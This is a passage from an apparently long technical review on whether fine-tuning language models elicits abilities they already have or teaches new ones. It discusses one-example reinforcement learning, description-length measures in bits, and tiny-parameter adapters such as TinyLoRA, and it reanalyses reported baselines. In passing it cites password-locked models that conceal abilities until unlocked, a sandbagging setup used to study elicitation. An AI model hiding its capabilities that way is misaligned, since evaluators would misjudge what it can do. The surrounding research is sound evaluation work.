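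Another control replaced the label with a wrong number that the model never guessed, so the reward contained no information about the right answer. The model's best MATH500 score was 64.4%, compared with 74.8% for the original label. Together, the two controls suggest that the answer itself contributed roughly 7 to 10 points. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) used no label. It trained models only to be more confident on a single problem, and reports average maths scores about the same as those from the same training on thousands of examples.

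This is good evidence for elicitation, but mostly of a mundane kind. A better test of whether the model could already do the maths is to prompt it without changing its weights. When Wang and colleagues put the sail problem and a model-written solution in the prompt of the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its MATH500 score rose from 51.0% to 75.4%, close to the 79.2% it reached after training on that problem.

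The zero-label point is often the least reliable one on the curve. *Position* (2025), a paper on the pitfalls of testing base models for reasoning, describes a base model that gave a wrong answer and then explained why it was wrong, as a textbook might. A grader that reads only the first token would count this as not knowing the answer. Researchers can also measure the baseline badly. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), a team led by Chandak re-examined seven papers reporting that reinforcement learning improved reasoning, and found that the models' scores from before that training were significantly too low.

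### Where one example stops working

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, repeated the one-example experiment with other models and tasks. Their results for maths and for two sets of logic puzzles, SynLogic and Operation, include the following:

| Model and test | Before training | One or two examples | Full training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.8% | 58.7–65.2% | 71.0% |
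| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5% | 0.8–2.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 32.5% | 30.3–33.1% | 38.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Operation | 60.4% | 69.2–73.6% | 76.0% |

Training on a single example worked where the base model could already find right answers fairly often in repeated attempts, but elsewhere only the full set helped. Random examples did about as well as those chosen by Wang and colleagues' selection method. The gap between one-example and full-set training is more informative than either score alone. On SynLogic, rewarding only the format left Qwen at 1.5%, so the jump to 42.6% can't come mostly from learning the format and is a plausible case of teaching.

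But the training on logic failed partly because Qwen never solved the selected SynLogic puzzle, so there was nothing to reward. When Wu and colleagues chose puzzles that it sometimes solved, training on one improved its accuracy on that type of puzzle but not on others. They take this as a sign that training on one example exploits existing abilities, but the model could equally be a strong learner that picked up one narrow trick.

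Other follow-ups had mixed results. *Resource-Efficient Reinforcement for Reasoning Large Language Models via Dynamic One-Shot Policy Refinement* (2026) reports that one-example training did worse than ordinary training on most maths benchmarks and often stopped improving early. In *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025), training on critiques of solutions to one problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average maths score from 27% to 42%. But stronger models wrote those critiques, which provided far more outside information than a single answer would.

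### Slow curves and the saturation objection

A slow learning curve can also mislead, as the password-locked models showed on MMLU. Sometimes a model improves slowly because the target is hard to imitate. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on long worked solutions, keeping the number of updates fixed while varying how often each solution appeared. Olmo 3 averaged 39% on three hard benchmarks after 32 passes through 1,600 solutions, but 17% after one pass through 51,200. Models trained for a single pass finished 24% of their answers, compared with about 89% after 32 passes. Someone who plotted the single-pass curve would have greatly overestimated how many examples the model needed.

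This matters for the best-known objection to elicitation accounts. The 2023 paper LIMA proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training mostly supplies style. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx argued that a handful of examples should then be enough for scores to plateau, and found that it wasn't. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples of maths, coding, instruction following and multi-step reasoning questions. Scores (P) followed a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), where D is the number of examples and b is a fitted constant. Under such a law, each tenfold increase in examples multiplies the score by the same factor, so the curve never fully flattens.

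When GPT-4o sorted the models' mistakes by type, formatting errors had largely stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning errors continued to fall. The choice of measure also made a large difference. Llama-3 8B solved 14.7% of GSM8K problems after training on LIMA's 1,000 chat examples, compared with 46.5% after 1,000 maths examples. Yet GPT-4o preferred the chat-trained model's answers 84% of the time, so anyone relying on its judgement would have mistaken a helpful tone for skill at maths.

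So format learning can't explain the whole curve. But the later gains aren't necessarily new skills, since Raghavendra and colleagues allow that models may be learning to *apply* their reasoning more effectively. Every model also trained for three passes through its data, so the one with 7,500 maths examples trained about 75 times as long as the one with 100. Given what Kopiczko and colleagues found, some of the slow improvement may come from the extra training rather than the extra examples.

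Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the answer depends on the target score. They measured how much information they had to add to a model for it to reach a given score on GSM8K. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reached 72.2% with 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte. Reaching 78.4% took up to 151 kilobytes, roughly 275 times as much, and adding more barely raised the score. Someone who sets the target at 70% will call this elicitation, while someone who wants 95% may conclude that the model still has a lot to learn.

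The reply is right, but it means that the question "did fine-tuning teach the model maths?" no longer has a single answer. Researchers can at least choose the target before they see the curve. They also need a better unit than the labelled example, since a one-letter answer and a ten-page solution each count as one. Donoway and colleagues list the number of examples needed among the measures that don't cleanly separate elicitation from teaching, and propose counting bits instead.

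## How many bits did the training add?

The loss measures, in bits, how much information each label gives the model. Donoway and colleagues use it to calculate excess description length (EDL). The calculation needs only the loss on each training label when the model first sees it and the loss on held-out questions at the end of training, both of which fine-tuning produces anyway.

### From loss to bits

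In the derivation, Alice has fine-tuned a model and wants Bob to have an identical one. Sending him the weights could take billions of bits. But Bob already has the base model, the training questions and the exact training recipe. He lacks only the answers, so Alice can send those and let him repeat the training.

She can also use the model to compress the answers. When the sender and receiver share a set of probabilities, arithmetic coding lets them transmit an outcome of probability p in about −log₂ p bits, the same formula as the loss. If the model gives an answer a probability of 93%, sending it takes about 0.1 bits.

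Alice codes the first answer using the base model's probabilities and sends it. Bob decodes it, and both of them train their copies on it. The copies are still identical, so Alice can code the second answer with the updated model, and so on to the end of the data. Donoway and colleagues call the total cost the prequential (short for "predictive sequential") minimum description length:

MDL = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ

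Here ℓᵢ is the loss on answer i from a model that has trained only on the answers before it. Alice codes each answer before training on it, so memorising an answer doesn't shorten its code. If she and Bob then make further passes through the same data, she sends nothing more, so only the first pass counts toward the code length.

Some of those bits are no use for predicting anything else. Even a fully trained model can't predict every answer with certainty, so part of Alice's message is detail that doesn't carry over to new questions. To remove that part, Donoway and colleagues subtract what the finished model would still need for n new answers:

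EDL = MDL − n · L_test

L_test is the finished model's average loss on held-out questions. On a graph of the training loss, EDL is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at L_test. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses much the same area to estimate how much learnable structure a dataset contains, as distinct from randomness. EDL shouldn't be negative on average unless some of the training makes the model worse on new questions, so a clearly negative value is a sign of overfitting.

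### Two learning curves

Suppose two models both start with a loss of 1 bit on yes-or-no questions, which is no better than guessing. One already has the skill, and its loss falls to 0.1 after a single example. The other lacks the skill, and its loss stays at 1 until it has trained on 100 examples, then drops to 0.1.

For the model that has the skill, one example gives an MDL of 1 bit. Subtracting the final loss of 0.1 leaves an EDL of 0.9. Every further example adds 0.1 to the MDL and 0.1 to the amount subtracted, so EDL stays at 0.9 however long the training goes on. In the table, each row is a separate training run that stops after n examples:

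| n | Elicitation: EDL | per example | Teaching: EDL | per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.9 | 0.018 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 100 − 10 = 90 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.0009 | 190 − 100 = 90 | 0.09 |

Both models improve by the same amount, but teaching takes 100 times as many bits as elicitation. EDL per example only falls during elicitation, while during teaching it rises before it falls. The curve's shape helps distinguish the two because nobody has a principled threshold for how many bits are too many for elicitation.

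A low EDL is evidence of elicitation when it comes with a large improvement, but it means little by itself. At n = 50, for example, the second model has an EDL of 0 because it hasn't learned anything yet.

In this example, EDL is just the number of examples the model needed multiplied by 0.9, but it differs more from a label count when labels vary in size. The password-locked models needed a few hundred labels on the multiple-choice exam MMLU but often only one demonstration on tasks with long answers. A choice among four options carries 2 bits if the model is guessing evenly, so 300 labels carry at most about 600 bits. A single written solution may well carry a few hundred. The two results look much more alike in bits than in number of examples, as we would hope, since the models had the skill in both cases.

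### Random labels, hidden rules and rare skills

Donoway and colleagues use several toy models to show how EDL behaves. The simplest has random labels. If 1,000 yes-or-no labels come from coin flips, Alice needs 1,000 bits to send them, and she still needs 1 bit for each new label when she uses the finished model. EDL is therefore 0, even if the model later memorises all 1,000, because EDL measures only the stored information that helps with new questions.

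Another toy model shows why one example can be enough. Suppose a model gives equal probability to three ways of answering "What is 2 + 2?": "4", "2 × 2" and "a simple addition problem". One training example identifies the right kind of answer, which takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Alice needs those bits only once, but with the finished model, every later answer takes about 1.6 fewer bits to encode. A few bits can therefore produce a very large gain in a model that can already add.

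Donoway and colleagues argue that one label can remove more uncertainty than EDL records. If a label identifies the right rule among m equally likely ones, it removes log₂ m bits of uncertainty, or 3 bits for eight rules. EDL can't exceed the number of bits needed to send the label, which they put at log₂ k for k possible labels, or 1 bit for a yes-or-no label.

These are different quantities, but the example exaggerates the gap. It assumes that one label rules out all but one rule and that the rules split evenly among the possible labels, which can both be true only if there are as many possible labels as rules. With eight rules and two possible labels, an even split leaves four rules after the first example, so it takes three labeled examples to find the right one. If only one rule predicts "yes", then a "yes" identifies it, but the model gave that answer a probability of one eighth, so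 sending it takes 3 bits.

When the model has only partly identified the rule, EDL is less than the information it has gained about the rule, because narrowing down the rule increases EDL only once it improves the model's predictions. For example, after one evenly split label, uncertainty about the rule has fallen from 3 bits to 2. If the four remaining rules still split evenly on new questions, the test loss is still 1 bit and EDL is 0.

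EDL also depends on how often the test questions draw on what the model learned. A rule that cuts the loss by 1 bit on 1% of test questions lowers the average loss by only 0.01 bits, and its contribution to EDL shrinks in proportion. A dangerous skill that a broad test rarely exercises would barely change EDL, so evaluators would have to measure it separately.

The toy model used to explain the rise in EDL per example has K separate concepts, and the learner learns each one from its first example. Early on, most test questions involve concepts the learner hasn't seen, so the test loss barely falls and EDL per example is low. EDL per example peaks after about 1.79 × K examples, when the learner has seen about five-sixths of the concepts, and then falls as examples start to repeat. With 100 concepts worth 1 bit each, the peak comes at about 179 examples, and total EDL levels off at 100 bits.

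This mathematics holds whether or not the concepts are new to the model. A base model with 100 latent skills, each needing its own example to bring it out, would produce exactly the same curve. So a rise in EDL per example may show only that the task has many separate parts.

Format can cause the opposite mistake, where teaching looks like elicitation because the experiment stopped too soon. If the model has to write "The answer is 12", it learns the first three words quickly, and EDL per example may fall early on even though the model would learn something new with more training. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself, or teaching the format beforehand. The effect is probably large in practice, since most of Qwen's gain from training on a single maths problem seems to have come from learning to give a proper answer.

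### Tests on real models

The companion study, *Bits That Count*, tried this on Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. According to Donoway and colleagues' summary, EDL per token fell steadily with more data when fine-tuning elicited an existing ability, but rose at first when it taught a new one. When the researchers shuffled the labels, EDL dropped to nearly zero.

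The best evidence comes from an experiment that changed what the model knew beforehand. After the model was taught multiplication in operator notation, it needed roughly 10 to 100 times less information for a task that had previously required teaching, and the EDL curve changed to the shape expected of elicitation.

This shows that having the relevant knowledge lowers EDL, but not that a low EDL always means the model already had the skill. Meng and colleagues' small models learned a new task from 20 examples, largely because they already knew a closely related one, so their EDL would presumably have been low too.

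*Bits That Count* also uses EDL to predict when LoRA, which trains only a small adapter, will do worse than full fine-tuning. LoRA falls behind once EDL per trainable parameter passes a threshold, which is about 0.01 to 0.1 bits in elicitation and above 1 bit in teaching. So if eliciting a skill takes 100 bits, LoRA should keep up as long as it has more than 1,000 to 10,000 trainable parameters. If teaching a skill takes 100,000 bits, LoRA would need up to about 100,000.

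When fine-tuning teaches a model something new, these thresholds could plausibly mark the point at which the adapter is full. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained adapters on sequences of random tokens, where the only way to improve is to memorise. The adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter on a small model and 2.0 to 2.5 on Qwen2.5 models.

But an adapter at the elicitation threshold is using at most 5% of that capacity, so something other than capacity must be limiting it. Perhaps elicitation needs a minimum number of weights in the right places, however little information they carry. Placement does matter for memorising. Tan and colleagues found that adapters in a small model's feed-forward layers held about 1.5 times as much as adapters of nearly the same size in its attention layers. Donoway and colleagues list the theory behind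 the thresholds as an open question.

### The same model can give different numbers

EDL depends on the training run as well as the model. Donoway and colleagues consider this desirable, because some recipes extract information more efficiently than others, and they advise researchers to keep the recipe fixed when comparing models. But the effect can be very large. Models normally train on batches of examples, and EDL counts every answer in a batch at its loss before the update. Suppose the model that needed only one example had trained in batches of 64. All 64 answers in the first batch would count as 1 bit each, and EDL would be 57.6 bits instead of 0.9, with the same base model and the same final loss. A learning rate that is too low inflates EDL in the same way.

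This case is a reason to trust the shape of the curve more than the total. EDL per example would stay flat at 0.9 for datasets of up to 64 examples, assuming one update is still enough, and fall for larger ones. It would never show the rise associated with teaching. The shape does have its own problem with tasks made of many parts.

The method so far covers only supervised fine-tuning. In RLVR, the model trains on its own answers, so Alice has no list of training answers to send. Counting the rewards instead would give only a loose upper limit. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per sampled answer, and in the one-problem experiment on Qwen, the model made more than a million attempts. The limit would therefore be over a million bits, even though the problem's answer is a single number.

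Tan and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, in bits. They trained the same adapter on three-digit addition with each method, and both raised accuracy from 77% to about 94% or slightly more. With supervised fine-tuning, the adapter stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, compared with about 57 with GRPO.

In another task, they planted secret codes in the training data. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the bits in the two-digit codes, while GRPO stored none because the model rarely guessed a code and so was rarely rewarded for one. The same gain in accuracy can therefore come with very different amounts of stored information. But these figures count memorised details, which EDL deliberately leaves out, so they don't measure which method taught the model more.

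EDL also can't show how a model got better. Donoway and colleagues point out that the improvement could reflect some kind of understanding or just a statistical regularity in the data, and that two models with similar EDL may work quite differently inside.

### The shortest program that reaches a score

Vergara-Browne and colleagues count bits in a way that doesn't depend on any one training recipe. They define the complexity of a task T at a target score δ as the length of the shortest program that reaches that score:

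C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

The program P has to be self-contained. To solve 90% of school maths problems, it would need to handle both English and arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. Conditional complexity, written C(T_δ | θ), is the length of the shortest program when it can also read a model's weights θ, which don't count towards its length. The difference between the lengths with and without the weights is the information that the model contains about the task. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest measuring this difference for dangerous tasks, because if it is small, releasing the model's weights doesn't make the task easier.

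No algorithm can calculate these lengths in general, so every estimate is only an upper bound. If researchers find a 4,000-bit program that scores 70%, they know that the complexity at 70% is at most 4,000 bits, but a shorter program might exist. They can't put a number on the difference either, because it is hard to find any decent program for these tasks without a model.

To get good upper bounds, they tried several ways of writing short programs. Some programs contained a prompt, usually with solved examples. Others contained compressed training data and fine-tuned the model when they ran. The rest contained the finished weights of an adapter. Plotting the best score at each length gives a length–performance curve. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on GSM8K, prompts did best at the shortest lengths, training data in the middle and adapters at the longest. But adapters can also be short.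 A method called TinyLoRA can work with just 13 parameters, which would take 208 bits at 16 bits per parameter, not counting the code.

In the most striking result, a 4,358-bit program brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2% on GSM8K. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the Python script as part of the program, but not the standard libraries it calls. When the program uses a prompt or a small training set, the script alone takes about 2,800 to 3,700 bits. So code for running the model made up at least 65% of the program, leaving no more than about 1,500 bits, or less than 200 bytes, for the prompt or training data. That seems too little to teach school maths. On English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised the 7-billion-parameter model from 22.6 to 34.4 BLEU.

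Counting this way can also show when other measures overstate how much fine-tuning added. Earlier work compressed the change that fine-tuning makes to a model to about 1 bit per parameter, and took this as a sign that fine-tuning adds little information. But SmolLM3 has 3 billion parameters, so its change would still take 3 billion bits. The maths training data is only about 30 million bits, so a program that contains the data and reruns the training could reproduce the same change at about a hundredth of the length.

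### Before and after post-training

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models with random weights, with pretrained weights, and after post-training, the fine-tuning that developers do before release. Random weights were nearly useless for GSM8K at any program length they tried. Pretrained weights made good scores possible, but the best scores required long programs. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, and SmolLM3 levelled off only at about 50 billion bits, or 6 gigabytes. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits scored hardly any better.

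They interpret this as post-training surfacing what the model learned in pretraining. But conditional complexity doesn't count information already in the weights, including anything that post-training put there. A short program would also be enough after post-training if post-training had taught the skill from scratch. The post-training data also included GSM8K training examples, which they acknowledge could partly explain the result.

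SmolLM3's best GSM8K score rose from 58.4% before post-training to 82.8% after it. None of the programs tested on the pretrained model came near the higher score. That looks more like teaching than surfacing what the model already knew, although a better program might exist.

### What the two measures count

A program that contains compressed training data is quite close to Alice's message to Bob, since both use the model to compress each batch before training on it. But the program also has to contain the questions and the script, while Alice sends only the answers. Every bit in the program counts toward its length, whereas EDL subtracts the part that the finished model still can't predict. In the teaching example with 100 examples, EDL is 90 bits and Alice's message is 100. The program would need those 100 bits plus the questions and a few thousand bits of code.

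Both measures tend to be too high. A poor training recipe inflates EDL, and a search that misses the shortest program leaves researchers with a longer one. Either error can make a latent skill look newly taught. A large gain from very few bits is therefore better evidence of elicitation than a high bit count is of teaching.

Even a low count can be misleading, because neither measure includes the amount of computation used. EDL counts bits only on the first pass through the data, and a short program can run for any length of time. A fairly short program could contain the rules of Go and a self-play algorithm like AlphaGo Zero's, and it could eventually learn to play extremely well without a pretrained model. So a short program is evidence that the model already had the skill only if any program that could produce the skill without the model would have to be long.

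Vergara-Browne and colleagues include this condition in their hypothesis, which covers only tasks that are complex without a model. Maths problems written in English very likely meet it. A puzzle with a few simple rules may well not, in which case a low bit count is weak evidence about what the base model knew. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* looks for the shortest description within a fixed limit on computation. Adding a similar limit to the definition of task complexity would at least rule out programs that succeed only by training for a very long time.

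## How few trainable parameters are enough, and what does that prove?

Researchers can also limit how much of a model can change during training, instead of counting bits in the training labels. They freeze nearly all the weights, train a few parameters, and measure how much of the usual gain remains. The argument is that a few parameters can't hold enough information to store a skill. Thirteen parameters at 16 bits each take up 26 bytes, just enough to write out the alphabet once. If changing them makes a model much better at school maths, its knowledge of maths must have been in the frozen weights.

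If training so few parameters is enough for a model to produce facts, that is close to proof that it already knew them, because nobody could fit a Limbum dictionary into 26 bytes. The evidence is weaker for skills, since a skill may need only a short instruction for using what the model already knows.

The idea goes back to research on intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of random directions in which training can still reach a chosen score. In 2020, Aghajanyan and colleagues argued that language models are easy to fine-tune because this number is low.

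### How an update shrinks to 13 numbers

A layer of a language model multiplies its input by matrices of weights. LoRA leaves each matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + AB

If W has d rows and k columns, A has d rows and r columns, and B has r rows and k columns, where r is the rank. For example, one layer of Qwen2.5-7B has a "query" matrix of 3,584 by 3,584, or about 12.8 million weights. At rank 1, A is a single column and B is a single row, so LoRA trains 7,168 numbers instead. LoRA normally adapts 196 matrices of various shapes in this model, and Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) report a total of about 2.5 million trainable parameters at rank 1.

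LoRA can't go lower without skipping some matrices. To get around this, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced TinyLoRA:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from a singular value decomposition of W, which splits the matrix into separate directions and ranks them by how strongly W acts along each. Morris and colleagues kept the top two directions, so each P is a two-by-two matrix. They filled the P matrices with fixed random numbers and trained only the coefficients v₁ to vᵤ, which many weight matrices in the network can share. If the whole network shares one coefficient, training sets a single number, which controls how much of one fixed random mixture is added throughout the network. The mixture contains nothing about maths, so anything the model learns in fine-tuning has to be in that number.

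### How much of the gain survives

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half the performance gap, and that closing 95% of it took thousands to tens of thousands. A logistic (S-shaped) curve fitted the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap closed across task formats, model sizes and model families. These counts are upper bounds, since a better choice of parameters might do the same with fewer.

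It is hard to set a threshold between elicitation and teaching because the curve is smooth, with no point that marks where one ends and the other begins. Suppose that training 100 parameters closes half the gap and training 10,000 closes 95%. A logistic curve through those two points, plotted against the logarithm of the parameter count, gives about 19% at 10 parameters and 81% at 1,000.

Morris and colleagues went smaller and compared two kinds of training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version of the model already tuned to follow instructions, on the school maths problems of GSM8K:

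| Trainable parameters | RLVR | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Morris and colleagues found that training even a single parameter with RLVR added about 4 points. They also found that larger models need fewer trainable parameters, in absolute terms, to reach 95% of their fully fine-tuned score. This fits the elicitation account, since larger models generally know more before fine-tuning. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge may already be stored in the model and that only the style has to change, for instance towards longer answers.

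### Which score did the training start from?

The 76% baseline conflicts with another table, where Morris and colleagues list Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at 88.2% on GSM8K before their training. If that were the right starting point, training 13 parameters would have added only about 3 points.

The 88.2% appears to belong to a different model. Morris and colleagues took the baselines in that table from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which lists the same scores on all six maths benchmarks for Qwen2.5-7B before any instruction tuning. The fully fine-tuned row also appears to belong to a different model. So a difference in prompts doesn't explain the 88.2%, but it may well explain the 76%. When Kulkarni and colleagues tested the untrained Instruct model with their own prompt and grader, it scored 91.7%, about what Morris and colleagues got after training 13 parameters.

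The other benchmarks show much the same pattern. The middle column below gives the scores that Morris and colleagues report after training 13 parameters on harder maths problems, and the last column gives Kulkarni and colleagues' scores for the Instruct model with no training:

| Benchmark | Listed baseline (base model) | Instruct, 13 parameters trained | Instruct, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.2% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
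| MATH500 | 64.6% | 74.6% | 75.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 30.1% | 36.3% | 36.8% |
| AMC 2023 | 30.0% | 54.5% | 50.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3% | 16.0% | 13.3% |
| Minerva Math | 25.7% | 27.1% | 41.2% |

Small differences mean little because the two groups used different settings, and AMC and AIME have only 40 and 30 problems. The gap on Minerva Math is so large that the groups probably graded answers differently. Still, most of the apparent gain from training 13 parameters disappears when the result is compared with the right model.

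Kulkarni and colleagues also trained the Instruct model with TinyLoRA. Reinforcement learning with up to 16 parameters changed its GSM8K score by less than half a point. They shared the coefficients across the network differently from Morris and colleagues, so this isn't an exact replication, but it suggests there was almost nothing left to gain. The 95% that Morris and colleagues reached with 120 parameters may include a few points of real improvement.

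If the model can already score about 91% before fine-tuning, it didn't learn school maths from 13 trained parameters, so these findings are still consistent with elicitation. But the result is much less surprising than the title "Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters" implies. It resembles the one-problem experiment on Qwen, where most of the gain came from giving a proper answer.

### Less randomness and fewer loops

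Kulkarni and colleagues' results for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B show more directly what a tiny update does. They scored the model on GSM8K with sampling, which picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Before training, the model scored 64.9% with sampling and 88.0% with greedy decoding. Reinforcement learning on 16 parameters raised the sampled score by 12.7 points and the greedy score by only 0.5.

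So those 16 parameters mostly made the model's random choices less harmful. Switching to greedy decoding, which requires no training, helped more. Similarly, on MATH500, training 256 parameters raised the sampled score from 43.5% to 60.4%, still below the untrained model's greedy score of 64.0%. But LoRA with 81 million parameters reached 72.0%, so the larger update did something that a change of decoding couldn't.

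Another of their models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, often ended its greedy answers to GSM8K problems by repeating itself. Training two parameters raised its greedy score by about 27 points, partly because the update suppressed this repetition. A benchmark score can rise because a model has stopped repeating itself or because it has learned some maths, but anyone who read the answers would see the difference.

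### Why Qwen needs fewer parameters than Llama

Morris and colleagues found that Qwen models generally needed about a tenth as many trainable parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance. With fewer than five trainable parameters, Llama barely improved. With 100, a 3-billion-parameter Llama scored 60% on GSM8K and a Qwen model of the same size scored 74%.

In October 2026, Kulkarni and colleagues tested ten models from four families. Reinforcement learning on at most four parameters changed the scores of Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B by no more than 1.9 points on GSM8K or MATH500. But rank-32 LoRA raised the GSM8K scores of Llama and Mistral by about 19 points each with greedy decoding.

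One explanation is that Qwen already had more of the skill. Zeng and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B checked its work and tried alternatives about as often before reinforcement learning as after, while Llama 3.1-8B checked its work and listed cases three to four times as often after training. Qwen may also have seen some of the benchmark problems in pretraining, in which case a small update could be bringing out remembered answers.

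The other explanation is that Llama has the skill but TinyLoRA can't bring it out. A few coefficients can change the weights only within a small, randomly chosen subspace, and Kulkarni and colleagues suspect that this subspace contains no useful direction for Llama and Mistral. Chance does play a part. On MATH500, reinforcement learning improved Qwen2.5-7B by 4.8 points with one parameter but only 2.2 with two, because each parameter count uses a new random subspace and the larger one doesn't contain the smaller.

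Llama's training also provided a weaker signal. Llama solved about 3% of its training attempts, compared with 42% for Qwen2.5-7B. In 90% of its groups of four attempts, all four earned the same reward, and this kind of reinforcement learning can't learn from such groups. LoRA still improved Llama on the same problems, so the signal was of some use, but a very small adapter may need a better one. A fair comparison would match the difficulty of the problems to each model, which Zeng and colleagues found necessary for reinforcement learning in general.

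### The update size also measures the training signal

Morris and colleagues' model reached 91% when they trained 13 parameters with RLVR, and 83% when they used SFT instead. SFT needed an update 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RLVR, and worked best with at least a million parameters. Since the model and task were the same, the two methods should have needed about the same number of parameters if that number measured only how much of the skill was missing.

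Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to what the model has to absorb under each method. In SFT, the model has to copy a solution's wording and layout too, because nothing marks which parts matter for getting the right answer. In RLVR, the reward depends only on the answer, so details that don't affect correctness tend to cancel out over many attempts.

RLVR gives the model much less information than SFT. The GSM8K run used 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each and three passes, so the model received at most 90,000 right-or-wrong rewards, or 90,000 bits. If a written solution carries a few hundred bits, 7,500 of them carry well over a million. Neither amount fits into 26 bytes, but SFT uses some of that space to match the style of the solutions, while RLVR uses it for whatever raises the score.

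A sparse signal doesn't seem to be essential, though. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) first trained a teacher model by reinforcement learning. A student using TinyLoRA then wrote its own answers and received feedback from the teacher on every token, which is much denser than a single reward per answer. On maths, this gave about 10% higher training rewards than applying reinforcement learning to TinyLoRA directly for the same number of steps. SFT may therefore have fallen short because the model wasn't practising on its own answers. Morris and colleagues caution that SFT could behave differently if it used such answers.

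The gain also depends on how researchers search for parameter values. Kulkarni and colleagues' 27-point gain on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B came from Bayesian optimisation, which tries settings, fits a statistical model to the scores, and uses that model to choose the next setting. Reinforcement learning on two parameters gained only 3 points. Results varied a lot between runs, but a researcher who had tried only reinforcement learning would have concluded that two parameters were nearly useless for this model.

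### What a small update can rule out

A tiny update does rule out one kind of teaching, which is memorising the training answers. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound that makes this precise. Suppose an update takes C bits to write down, the training set has m problems, and the researchers sample n answers to each. With probability at least 1 − δ, accuracy on new problems of the same kind is no lower than

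training accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) · √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m]

For a 208-bit update and 7,500 problems, with δ at 5% and n large, the second term is about 0.10. A model that gets 91% of its training problems right would therefore get at least about 81% of new ones right. For rank-1 LoRA on Qwen2.5-7B, at 16 bits per parameter, the term is above 40, so the formula guarantees nothing. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments on maths, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6 to 11% of the models' actual accuracy.

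But the bound doesn't show whether the base model already had the skill, because it applies equally to a short update that makes the model do something new. Only the update's final size counts, so Zhu and colleagues can explore with a large adapter first and then compress the result into a small one.

For example, "Work from the inside out and write down each intermediate string" is a very short instruction for evaluating nested combinations of the string functions in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. If a 26-byte update made a model follow this instruction, the update clearly wouldn't contain the functions themselves. But it could have given the model a way of combining them that it had never used, and many people would call that a new skill.

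### Needing many parameters doesn't prove teaching

The opposite inference, that a model is learning something new if it needs many trainable parameters, is even less reliable. Judging by Morris and colleagues' SFT results alone, Qwen would seem to need about a million parameters for school maths, which it could already do before fine-tuning. Llama and Mistral improved a lot only with the larger adapters, which could mean either that they lacked part of the skill or that the smaller adapters couldn't bring it out.

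Comparisons between LoRA and full fine-tuning have the same ambiguity. Morris and colleagues cite a 2025 study by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab in which rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning, though even rank-1 LoRA trains about 3 million parameters on an 8-billion-parameter Llama. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual trade-off, in which a small update preserves more of the model's old knowledge but can fall behind when there is a lot to learn.

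Low-rank fine-tuning can also do worse than full fine-tuning when there is little reason to think the model is being taught anything new. In Morris and colleagues' table, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already specialised in maths, averaged 55.0% across six benchmarks with about 100,000 trained parameters, compared with 59.5% for full fine-tuning. With 196 parameters, the average was 43.7%, and the MATH500 score was slightly lower than before fine-tuning. Some improvements may need changes in many places at once, even if they add no new knowledge.

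### The missing control

To interpret a count of 13 or 10,000 parameters, researchers need to know how many it takes to teach a skill that the model definitely lacks. The TinyLoRA experiments don't include such a task. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that their results are limited to maths. Zhu and colleagues added three other subjects, but pretraining text contains plenty of all of them. *Bits That Count* comes closer, but its thresholds for bits per trainable parameter were for ordinary LoRA.

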